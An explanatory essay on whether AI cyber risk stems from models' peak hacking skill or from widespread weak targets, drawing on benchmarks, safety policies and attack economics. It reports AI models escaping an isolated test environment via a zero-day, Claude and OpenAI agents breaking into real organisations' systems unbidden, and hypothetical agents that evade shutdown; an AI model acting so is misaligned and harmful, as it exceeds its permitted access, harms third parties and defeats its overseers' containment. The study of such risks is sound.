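# Weak targets or peak skill: what drives the cyber risk from AI agents

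## What counts as a weak target, and what AI hacking tests measure

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. With a command line and a network connection, an agent can attempt many of the break-ins a human hacker can. Governments and AI companies therefore test new models for hacking ability, and most of their tests measure a model's peak skill, the hardest attack it can carry out. Some people judge the danger by peak skill, while others think that harm depends more on how many internet-connected systems almost anyone could break into, and that a moderately skilled model is enough for those.

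### An ordinary intrusion

Suppose a criminal wants to extort money from a company and does not much mind which one. He starts by looking for exposed systems, which are devices or services that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a login page for remote staff or a database that somebody put online for convenience. He can get a long list of candidates from internet-wide scanning, which means contacting very large numbers of internet addresses and recording which services respond. This takes some technical knowledge and patience. An attacker set on one particular company has a harder job, because he has to work with whatever that company exposes.

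The next step is initial access, when the attacker gets in. This can take as little skill as typing a factory password, or it can take a team of specialists months of work on a previously unknown flaw.

An attacker who breaks in usually lands on a machine that doesn't hold the valuable records or the backups, so he moves through the network, collecting passwords and trying them on other computers. This stage takes stamina more than brilliance. He has to remember what he has tried, keep track of how the network is laid out, and give up on dead ends. AI agents were bad at this until recently. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, written in late 2025 by the testing company Irregular, described models that often produced correct commands but lost their way in long operations. Newer models have completed simulated intrusions of dozens of steps.

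Finally, the attacker does the harm, by copying files to sell, locking them and demanding a ransom, or, more rarely, stopping machinery. Locking files takes little skill for someone who has ready-made criminal software, but interfering with a power plant's equipment in a controlled way takes knowledge of that equipment.

Many intrusions skip a stage. If a database of customer records is open to the internet and has no login, an attacker who finds it can open it and take the records, so a brilliant hacker would get no more from it than a mediocre one.

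### Three kinds of weakness

A misconfiguration is an insecure setting rather than a flaw in the software. One example is an office security camera that still accepts the password printed in its manual. The camera works as its maker intended, so a software update won't fix the problem, and somebody has to change the password.

A known vulnerability is a software flaw that has become public, usually with a fix available. For example, the maker of a file-sharing server might release a fix in March that a firm using the server still hasn't installed by June. The fix protects everyone who installs it, but attackers also learn from it that the flaw exists and roughly where to look.

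A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before the maker has a fix. For example, a spy agency might read a journalist's phone through a bug in a messaging app that the app's maker doesn't know about. The journalist would be exposed even if they had installed every update on the day it came out.

These cases form a rough scale of difficulty, which depends on how much of the attacker's work other people have already done. With the camera, the owner has done nearly all of it, and the attacker only has to notice the weakness. With the server, researchers have found the flaw, and often someone has published working attack code. With a zero-day, the attacker has to find the flaw, build an attack and keep the flaw secret for as long as he wants to use it.

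The scale is rough because knowing about a flaw is different from being able to use it. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical document that accompanies the model) reports that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped find several flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Conversely, a zero-day in a carelessly written product can be quite easy to find and use.

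Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers both ends of the scale. OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a zero-day. Claude models, which had internet access by mistake, got into the real systems of three organisations with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

A weak target is an exposed system that an attacker can enter with basic, well-known techniques. Weak targets include most systems with internet-facing misconfigurations, and systems with known vulnerabilities for which a working attack is already circulating. A hardened target is a system whose owners install updates, require strong logins and watch for intruders, so the same product can be weak or hardened depending on who runs it.

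### How developers test for hacking ability

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do in order to judge how dangerous it could be. Developers usually run it before release with the model's safeguards switched off, to learn what the model could do if somebody got around them. The results help developers decide what to block and who gets access. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) sorts tests of hacking ability into knowledge quizzes, privacy tests, capture-the-flag tasks, contests that combine attack with defence, and cyber ranges. Capture-the-flag tasks and ranges matter most here, together with a family of benchmarks on finding and exploiting software flaws.

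A capture-the-flag task is a hacking exercise whose aim is to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. Human hackers have long used such tasks for training and competition. These tasks suit AI testing because grading only requires checking whether the model submitted the right text. Most test one skill, such as breaking a badly designed cipher. The task specifies which machine or file to attack and guarantees that a weakness exists, so it doesn't test the ability to choose a target.

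Vulnerability-discovery benchmarks use real software instead of puzzles. CyberGym, for instance, has 1,507 tasks in which a model gets a general description of a flaw that researchers once found in an open-source program and has to find it again. Newer benchmarks also test whether a model can exploit the flaw. ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, awards up to 16 flags as a model advances from crashing the program to running its own code. These benchmarks concentrate on hard targets, since browsers are among the most carefully defended software, and a model can't succeed in them by using a default password.

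Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising or testing attacks and defences, come closest to a whole intrusion. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026) describes The Last Ones, a range that the institute, a British government body, built as a copy of a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Ranges often contain the faults of ordinary offices. Anthropic says the ranges that outside testers used on Mythos Preview had outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords.

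Even so, a cyber range differs from the internet in ways that affect both views. The Last Ones, a simulated company network, has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone had gained access to the network. A test on one simulated company cannot measure how often an agent would gain that access across the millions of networks it might try.

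### Cybench, from 10% to 100%

The history of one benchmark shows how quickly these tests become too easy for new models. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 professional-level capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. It ranks their difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team needed during the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The researchers chose tasks spread fairly evenly across that range, on a logarithmic scale, because they intended the benchmark to test better models and stay relevant for years.

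Each agent worked in a loop of at most 15 rounds. In each round, it issued a command, read the output and added that to a short memory. The eight models in the main experiment solved between 5% and 17.5% of the tasks without help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the most, and Claude 3 Opus solved 10%. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

Those low scores are little evidence of how a model would do against weak targets. One Cybench task contains two weaknesses: login details left in a file and a bug in the check on one-time passwords. Zhang and colleagues also ran the tasks as a series of smaller questions, and in their sample run GPT-4o correctly named the file with the login details but not the one with the bug. Carelessly stored login details are enough to get into many real systems, and a model could score very poorly on Cybench and still be able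 to use them.

Scores stayed low through late 2024, with most models under 25%, then jumped in the second half of 2025. Irregular reported a rise from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. The models did become more skilled, because Irregular saw the same jump on hard tasks it had kept private, where success went from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60% by late autumn. Some of the rise on the public tasks could in principle still be memorization, since those tasks and their solutions may have ended up in training data.

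The 82% may be slightly low, because Anthropic later found that its grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. In the corrected results, as transcribed on a web page headed *Section 3*, Claude Opus 4.5 (a model from that same November) scores 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 100%. Mythos Preview also scored 100% in April 2026, solving all 35 tasks that Anthropic was able to run on each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer gave enough information about the best models. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported no Cybench result among its capability tests and had retired CyberGym as well, because models were scoring too close to the maximum.

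### Why the tests keep getting harder

A test that every strong model passes cannot rank them. According to *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by the research group Epoch AI, this was one reason why Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked alike to observers, although the released version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Scores on many of the benchmarks the observers used were close to the maximum. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford's AI Index on how quickly this happens: "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

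Company policy also favors hard tests. Anthropic places models in one of two risk tiers for hacking. A model in the lower tier gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still depends on people for large operations. A model in the upper tier carries out whole operations by itself and develops new methods of attack. To find out whether a model is near the upper tier, the company needs tasks about as hard as the ones that separate the tiers, and guessing a default password is too easy to serve that purpose.

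When models solve a test, its designers mostly look for a harder one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for environments with active defenders, and the AI Security Institute has said it will build hardened ranges with monitoring and incident response. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had already beaten a harder range, a network with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

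David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that new benchmarks should also measure how much effort or money an attack takes. The AI Security Institute plans to track how AI-assisted attack campaigns perform on real systems. But nearly all benchmark scores are still the share of tasks an AI completes from a set chosen for difficulty. The scores aren't weighted by how common each weakness is in real systems, so a rise from 80% to 90% might put millions more systems within reach, or almost none.

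### The question

Exposed systems can be ranked from the easiest to break into to the hardest. A model's peak skill is the hardest system it can break into. Expected harm is the sum of the damage from each possible attack, weighted by how likely that attack is. Does expected harm depend on peak skill, or on the number of systems below a modest level of difficulty that many models passed long ago?

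If peak skill drives the risk, each new record on a hard test is evidence that the risk has grown. If weak targets drive it, much of the risk existed before the record, and it changes mainly with the number of weak systems and the cost of having agents try them all. Both can also contribute at once, since a skilled model that finds a flaw in a popular product may make many hardened systems weak at the same time.

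Which answer is closer to the truth turns on matters that people can go and measure, at least in part:

- how many weak systems are online, and how long they stay weak
- how breaches start, and in particular how often the way in was an easy one
- what AI agents exploit in practice, when they have a choice
- what additional skill gets an attacker that a cheaper model would not
- how severe the consequences of easy break-ins can be, whether one at a time or in very large numbers

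## The case that peak skill drives the risk

People who think peak skill drives the risk accept that the internet is full of weak targets, but they think the most skilled attackers help determine how many there are. A company can install every update, require strong logins and watch its network around the clock, and still become easy to break into overnight because somebody found a new flaw in its mail server. Proponents of this view also think that doing the worst damage requires getting through defences that stop ordinary attackers.

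### One flaw can weaken many systems

As an invented example, suppose 300,000 organisations run the same remote-login product, and all but 10,000 keep it up to date. An agent that knows only published attacks can get into the 10,000. Then a better agent finds a flaw that nobody knew about and writes a program that exploits it. The discovery takes rare skill but only has to happen once, because anyone who has the program can then get into all 300,000, and running it may take no more skill than attacking the 10,000 did.

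Most gains in skill are small and let a model break into only a few systems that were slightly too hard for it before. A zero-day in popular software, by contrast, makes many hard systems easy to break into for everyone who gets hold of the exploit. Someone who had counted the weak targets a day earlier would have missed nearly all of these systems.

Criminals have already tried to use AI this way. *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), a June statement to a US House subcommittee by the vice president of Google's threat intelligence group, describes criminals who used an AI model to help find a zero-day and turn it into a working attack. They planned to use it on many victims at once, but Google alerted the software's maker, and the two fixed the flaw before the attack could happen. This was the only zero-day that Google had confirmed an attacker had developed with AI. Joyce expected that others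 were already in use, but that was an inference, and one foiled plot can't show how common such attacks are.

AI models have quickly become better at exploiting software flaws. The most detailed results are for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of flaws in Chrome. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws in the same part of the browser that had become public more recently. Astra succeeded in running its own code far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while writing much less text. It also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack.

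Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a malicious file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

The browser attack matters because it reaches machines that are left out of counts of exposed systems. An office laptop may accept no connections from the internet, but its owner still opens web pages. But neither attack would get an intruder into an exposed server by itself, because the browser attack needs a victim to open a web page and the other needs an account on the machine.

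Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first, and Google has built CodeMender, a tool that finds and repairs them. But Joyce thought attackers might have the initiative in the short term. A repair protects only the organisations that install it, so the argument from a single flaw is strongest for software that many people use and few update promptly.

### Well-defended networks

Criminals after money can choose easy victims, but a spy agency that wants a particular country's weapons plans has to break into an organisation that holds them, and the people protecting those plans have usually thought about security. If the worst harm comes from attacks like the spy agency's, an AI agent that can only break into careless organisations poses a limited danger, however many of them it reaches.

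A 2026 report on "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" develops this thought furthest. The researchers use the term for AI systems that could plan and run whole hacking campaigns without human supervision, at the level of a sophisticated criminal group or better. To fix that level they borrow a scale from RAND, which ranks hacking operations by the people and money behind them:

| Level | Typical attacker | Resources for one operation |
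|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to 10 people and $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states, in their standard operations | Up to 100 people and $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Up to 1,000 people and $1 billion |

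An agent qualifies if it can match level 3, which the researchers describe as ten experienced hackers working for several months. It has to carry out multi-stage attacks against well-defended networks and stay hidden in them for weeks or even years. It also has to set up and maintain the computers it runs on, coordinate copies of itself, acquire money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt when defenders respond. Human operators could do some of this work, but their involvement would make the attack easier to trace.

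The researchers draw the line at level 3 for two reasons. They think that at this level hacking shifts from opportunistic break-ins to planned campaigns that can badly damage well-defended targets, and they cite the 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline as the work of a group at this level. They also think states become interested at this level, because an agent this skilled could spy on high-priority targets, attack infrastructure or gain access to an enemy's networks before a war.

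Their concern about losing control of such an agent also supports the view that peak skill drives the risk. An agent that its operators could no longer shut down would have to survive while skilled people hunted for it. Success on an unmonitored network is poor evidence that it could.

The same researchers give a reason to doubt that valuable targets are always hard to attack. They worry about regional utilities and healthcare providers, which have struggled to adopt even current good practice and so leave critical functions exposed. A hospital can be vital to its city and still run badly outdated software. The argument that valuable targets demand peak skill is therefore stronger for spying on governments than for disrupting everyday services.

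The researchers extrapolated from past progress and guessed that agents of this kind might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. Astra's browser and operating-system results are relevant to the offensive half of their definition. Those tests did not measure whether an agent could pay for its own computers or evade pursuers for months.

### What was scarce before AI

Attackers automated easy break-ins long before language models existed. The Morris worm spread by itself through about a tenth of the computers on the internet in 1988, and ready-made tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses have been commonplace for years. If programs already attempt every easy break-in, an AI agent that attempts them again adds little. On this argument, the new danger comes from AI agents making rare expertise widely available.

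Industry guidance also tends to support this view. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, advises companies to look for bottlenecks in hacking operations and ask whether AI would relieve them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, goes further. Under this policy, OpenAI tracks a type of danger only if, among other conditions, AI makes possible something that people could not have done with the tools of about 2021.

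However, OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible at a new scale, for a new kind of attacker or at a new cost. A million easy break-ins could count as new if following up on all of them was previously too expensive for anyone.

The argument from scarcity has a weakness, which is that exceptional skill was not the only thing in short supply. Older programs could guess passwords and spread, but they could not look around an unfamiliar network and decide which files were worth stealing. That usually took a competent criminal, whose working hours were also scarce. An agent that supplies those hours makes weak targets more dangerous, even without exceptional skill. It is therefore right to look for what AI adds, but the argument doesn't show that AI mostly adds peak skill.

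### The thresholds in developers' safety policies

OpenAI's policy covers both kinds of addition, at different levels. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks. It could do this by automatically carrying out whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", or by finding useful flaws and exploiting them automatically. At this level, OpenAI is concerned with a larger volume of existing kinds of attack.

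OpenAI's Critical level is about peak skill. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them across many well-protected critical systems. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a general goal. OpenAI explains that new kinds of operation generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

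OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release and for a Critical model while it is still in development. The company defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it wrote these thresholds for disasters rather than ordinary crime.

OpenAI's later post *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes even the High level in terms closer to peak skill. A model would qualify if it could develop zero-day attacks that work remotely against well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. That short description omits the scaling up of ordinary attacks, which is prominent in the policy itself.

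OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and it confirmed the rating on September 1. It released Astra two days later, at first limiting access to the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The definitions may soon change, because OpenAI is rewriting the policy, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August.

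Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, updated in April 2026, defines its threshold by harm rather than difficulty. A model reaches the critical level if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. The wording doesn't require a hardened target or a zero-day, so a mediocre agent that disabled thousands of poorly defended clinics could qualify if Google judged the total harm severe.

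Google also has a lower category for risks that are significant but not severe. It applies that category to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment, but not to hacking. A steady rise in smaller break-ins could therefore fall below every threshold in the policy unless the total expected harm was severe.

Anthropic keeps its two hacking tiers out of the table of thresholds in its main policy. The four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and hacking skill alone doesn't cross any of them. Anthropic reserves this policy for the most extreme outcomes, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and handles legal definitions of catastrophic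 risk in separate documents.

The companies support the peak-skill view less uniformly than their choice of tests might suggest. OpenAI's highest level reflects that view, but Google's threshold depends on a forecast of harm, which someone on either side of the dispute could make.

### How quickly the skill spreads

A single expert-level agent under its developer's control might do little damage. The peak-skill view is more worrying if the same ability soon reaches people who would misuse it. People who hold this view expect the ability to spread within months, through cheaper models and through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

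Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, who testified at the same hearing as Joyce, described one route, called adversarial distillation. A rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission, and so gains some of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the effort. The rival's model may lack the stronger model's safeguards. Google notes that even when developers train safeguards into a model, anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that make it work) may be able to remove those safeguards.

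The AI Security Institute has estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles about every eight months. If a cheaper model follows the same trend a year behind the best one, it can complete tasks about a third as long, since 2 to the power of 12/8 is roughly 2.8. A year later it can do what the best model does today. Peak skill today would then indicate what many attackers will soon be able to do.

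This calculation assumes a delay of a year, but the length of the delay is what people need to know. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have an advantage before attackers catch up. The claim that this period will be brief is a forecast from a company that sells to those defenders. In November 2026 the company introduced a model for security teams, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes as trained to find flaws and confirm that they are exploitable.

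But Joyce also told Congress that adversaries do not need breakthrough models to find flaws. They have done it with less sophisticated models by wrapping them in purpose-built software that organises their work. This makes the spread of zero-day discovery more plausible, since attackers need not wait for a copy of the best model. It also makes a model's score on the hardest tests a less reliable guide to who can find a zero-day.

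### From a flaw to a profit

Finding a software flaw does not by itself earn an attacker money or harm anyone. The attacker still has to build an exploit that works reliably, reach computers that run the software, find something valuable on them, and use it to make money or do damage. A model might be excellent at finding flaws but very poor at these later steps. If so, a long list of AI-discovered zero-days would mostly help the software makers who receive it.

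The difficulty of turning a flaw into a working exploit used to be a strong reason for calm. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, almost never managed it in Firefox. Astra turned unknown flaws into complete attacks on both browsers and operating systems, so much less of that difficulty remains, at least for those targets.

People and AI models can also share the rest of the work in an attack. The criminals in Google's case had their own plan for using the exploit, so they didn't need their AI model to run an extortion business. Others have started to automate the later stages. Joyce described a suspected Chinese group whose agent mapped its targets and switched between hacking tools on its own. A North Korean group sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse exploits, and built up a collection that would have been impractical to manage without AI. In OpenAI's own tests, agents broke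 into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

The objection still partly holds when there are many victims. In the invented example above, the attacker could rob any of 300,000 organisations, but he can't negotiate 300,000 ransoms, and each theft makes it more likely that someone will notice the flaw and fix it. He needs either a few very valuable victims or agents that can do the routine parts of the crime cheaply.

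## The case that weak targets drive the risk

Most people who break into computers for a living want money and care little who it comes from. They have never had time to try every weak system on the internet, so they have mostly relied on attacks that a program can repeat millions of times and saved their own effort for victims rich enough to justify it. An AI agent can now do much of the work that criminals had to do themselves, for the price of the computing. On this view, a dental practice that no criminal would have spent an afternoon on becomes worth attacking, even though its security is no worse than before and the agent is no more skilled than the criminal.

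The argument depends on how much attacks cost and how much they earn. Two Microsoft researchers, Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio, worked out much of the economics years before AI agents could hack.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that don't

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, sorted attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. An attack is scalable if doubling that number less than doubles the cost. Spam is scalable because sending ten million messages costs hardly more than sending five million. In a non-scalable attack, each person takes separate effort, so attacking twice as many people costs twice as much. For example, a fraudster who studies a finance director's habits before writing to her has to start again with the next one.

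In Herley's model, an attacker's reward is the number of people attacked, times the share who fall for it, times the average amount taken from each victim. Herley compares two attackers with the same budget. One sends 350 million spam emails, as a real campaign did, and earns about $2,800, which Herley assumes just covers the cost. The other spends an hour on each target, so at the US minimum wage, $2,800 pays for attacks on 386 people.

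More persuasive messages don't close a gap that wide. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for a generic fraudulent email and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for a personalised one. But each message in the spam campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent, so personalising it would pay only if the extra work cost at most two or three thousandths of a cent. *Attack Once, Compromise All?* (Hetzel, Nemes and Müller-Quade, 2026) remarks that AI may have overturned this conclusion, but doesn't calculate whether it has.

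The attacker who works by hand therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average and whom she can identify from outside. Few people fit that description. Herley told a 2010 workshop that "most users never see most attacks," according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

Many small organisations are unattractive targets for both automated and manual attacks. Their systems vary too much for one program to rob them all, and they have too little money to be worth a human attacker's time.

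### Why so many weak systems escape harm

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2013) set out to explain why most users escape harm despite weak security. In one survey they cite, 90% of people reused passwords across accounts, yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%. If attackers exploited every weakness they could, nearly everyone would be a victim.

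Their explanation is that an attack has to pay on average, over everyone the attacker tries. He can't tell beforehand which attempts will work, and he pays for the failures as well. In its simplest form, the condition is:

success rate × value of a success > cost of an attempt

The full version adds up the attacker's expected gains from everyone he attacks and reduces the total by the chance that someone else, such as the victim's bank, stops the fraud.

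In one hypothetical example, 1% of people use their dog's name as their bank password. An attacker can discover the dog's name automatically for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%, so he gets into about one account for every million people he tries. The trick is so simple that others will try it too, and if 100 attackers break into the same accounts, each can expect a hundredth of the money. With $100 in an account, one attempt is worth a millionth of a dollar. People with these weak passwords mostly escape harm because there are too few of them to be worth finding.

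This makes it hard to measure danger by counting weak systems. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley wrote that most assets escape "not because they are impregnable but because they are not targeted". A million systems with poor passwords might all become victims, or attackers might have ignored them for years because they held nothing worth the trouble. Telling which is true requires knowing how much an attempt costs and how much a success earns.

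By the same reasoning, a clean record is poor evidence that a system is safe. If a system has survived only because attacking it took too much effort, its owner has reason to worry when attacks become easier.

Florêncio and Herley wrote about consumers and left out attackers who want revenge, fame or secrets. A company usually has more to lose than a consumer, and no bank will reverse the damage from a ransomware attack. The condition for profit still applies to criminals who attack companies, but the numbers from the consumer examples don't.

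### An example in which only the cost falls

Suppose a criminal has a list of 100,000 small firms with poorly secured systems. One attempt in a hundred ends in a payment, and the average payment is $1,000, so an attempt brings in $10 on average. Each attempt takes two hours of a skilled person's time, which costs $50, so the criminal leaves these firms alone. Then an agent becomes available that can make the same attempt for $2, with the same success rate and average payment.

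| | Skilled person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $50 | $2 |
| Average return from an attempt | $10 | $10 |
| Average profit from an attempt | –$40 | $8 |
| Cost per success | $5,000 | $200 |

If the agent works through the whole list, 1,000 firms pay a total of $1 million, and the criminal has spent $200,000.

Cost per success is the total spending on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. To break even, a criminal must collect at least this much from the average successful attack. If the cost falls from $5,000 to $200, the criminal no longer needs fairly prosperous victims and can break even by attacking almost any business.

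The agent doesn't have to be as good as the person it replaces. If it succeeded half as often, an attempt would still bring in $5 on average and cost $2. Competition would reduce the profit. Five gangs that attacked the same firms and shared the takings would only break even, but the firms would still be attacked.

When attempts are cheap, attackers also have less need to choose their victims well. Herley compares the choice to medical screening, because the attacker uses outward signs to tell the few profitable targets from the rest. Suppose that one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to cover his costs. The signs he uses must then be about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the others. By comparison, the figures Herley quotes imply that a positive mammogram is only about 14 times as common among women with breast cancer as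 among women without it. If attempts became 100 times cheaper, the attacker would need only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common among profitable targets would be enough.

### New ways to make money

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, applied this reasoning to language models. They imagined a criminal group with good technical skills but limited money and staff. An attack earns the group the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building an exploit.

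They thought models could lower the cost of finding flaws in software that few people use. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one for a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals concentrate on popular products. Security researchers do too, because finding flaws in those products can earn them rewards and recognition. Obscure programs may therefore contain simple flaws that nobody has looked for.

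To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54, and the researchers confirmed 19 by hand, three of them serious. The run cost $270, or $90 for each serious flaw, and the researchers judged that it would not have been profitable for a criminal at the time. When they reported the flaws, only one developer replied, and that developer fixed the problem.

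An attacker who used one of these flaws would technically be using a zero-day, although finding it took far less skill than finding a flaw in the browser itself. Some software is therefore easy to attack but not on any list of known vulnerabilities, so a count of weak targets based on such lists would be too low.

Carlini and colleagues also expected models to raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware treats every victim alike: it locks the files and demands money. A model could first read the files and work out what each victim would pay to keep private. The researchers tried this on about half a million emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. A language model found more than 600 passwords, over 95% of them correct, while a conventional search tool found slightly more than 300, just under 70% of them correct. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also worked out from one employee's emails that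 he was having an affair with a colleague, which no search for passwords or card numbers would have revealed.

Attackers have had to choose between robbing many people crudely and robbing a few carefully. An AI model that reads every victim's files could let the same attacker rob many people carefully.

The weak point was the price. The conventional tool processed all the emails for $1.50, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100 and the search for blackmail material would have cost several thousand dollars. Carlini and colleagues were counting on prices to keep falling, with some reason, because GPT-4o mini was already better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. They also wrote that models were not yet good at finding zero-days in popular software, but GPT-6 Astra has since done so in a hardened browser. That strengthens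 the case for worrying about peak skill, but it doesn't refute their argument about obscure software, where a much weaker model was already finding flaws.

### Organisations that relied on being ignored

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) say that "trailing-edge organizations" stand to lose most if attacks become cheap. These organisations depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install updates. Such organisations are common. According to UK government figures they cite, 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

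Some of these organisations lag because of inertia or internal politics. Others have bet that nobody will bother to attack them, which Murphy and Stone think was often reasonable. Attacks needed people at most stages, there were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, and the police sometimes caught those who did the most damage. Much of the cost of a breach also falls on the customers whose details leak, rather than on the company.

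AI could make it riskier to leave systems poorly defended. An agent can run much of an attack by itself, and a beginner can follow a model's instructions for the rest. Investigators may also find it harder to identify the culprit, because they often recognise hackers by their working hours, reused code and other habits, which an attack run by an agent may not show.

Murphy and Stone infer the shortage of labour from the gap between the numbers of attackers and possible victims, without measuring it directly. The gap could also exist because criminals held back for fear of provoking a government. Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint would be hard to keep up once many more people could attack, and that attackers are poor at predicting how much damage they will do.

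The main case study is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. On March 6, 2017, the makers of software that Equifax used announced a serious flaw in it. Equifax updated its systems within days but missed an old web application. Hackers working for the Chinese state began their attack on May 13, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. They stole records on about 148 million Americans. An audit years earlier had found eight faults in how Equifax handled updates, and the company had not acted on the audit's recommendations. The case is good evidence that even a large company with security staff can leave a known weakness open for months. But Equifax was a valuable target and its attackers were not after money, so the case provides little evidence that cheap attacks change who gets hit.

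AI also helps defenders, and a tool that automatically listed every machine might have found the forgotten application. But such a tool has to fit each company's mix of systems, and somebody has to pay for it and install it. Faster software fixes won't help much either if organisations take months to apply them. Murphy and Stone also doubt that organisations can safely wait for an attack before they pay to modernise. Modernising can take years, and after a wave of attacks everyone would be trying to hire the same few experts.

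Murphy and Stone recommend that an organisation put one senior person in charge of security, with the power to order changes. They say it should also keep a full list of its machines and software, measure how long updates take to reach them, check suppliers' security records before buying, and use AI tools to review any code it writes itself. They want governments to let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence, to subsidise security audits for small firms, and to invest in defensive technology. The right to sue would mainly influence large companies because, as Murphy and Stone admit, a small firm might not know that it was breaking the rules.

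### What an agent adds to a scanner

The objection that programs already attempt the easy break-ins is largely right for the easiest targets, such as a camera that still has its factory password. The objection is stronger because attackers compete for these targets, so a newcomer finds that others have already taken whatever was there.

Agents add more when systems differ from one another. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) contrasts older tools, which follow fixed rules to exploit known flaws, with agents that can adapt to an unfamiliar system and continue after a partial success. Carlini and colleagues tested something close to this by setting up five web applications that used different frameworks and a total of four programming languages. They had an agent alter each application to secretly record users' passwords. A programmer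 would normally have to write a separate attack for each one. Given the same instructions every time, the agent made the change correctly in all five on its first attempt, although it failed to restart one.

The researchers in that test had already given the agent access to the servers, so the test shows only what an agent can do after a break-in. Attacks might also remain profitable even if the agent often fails. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

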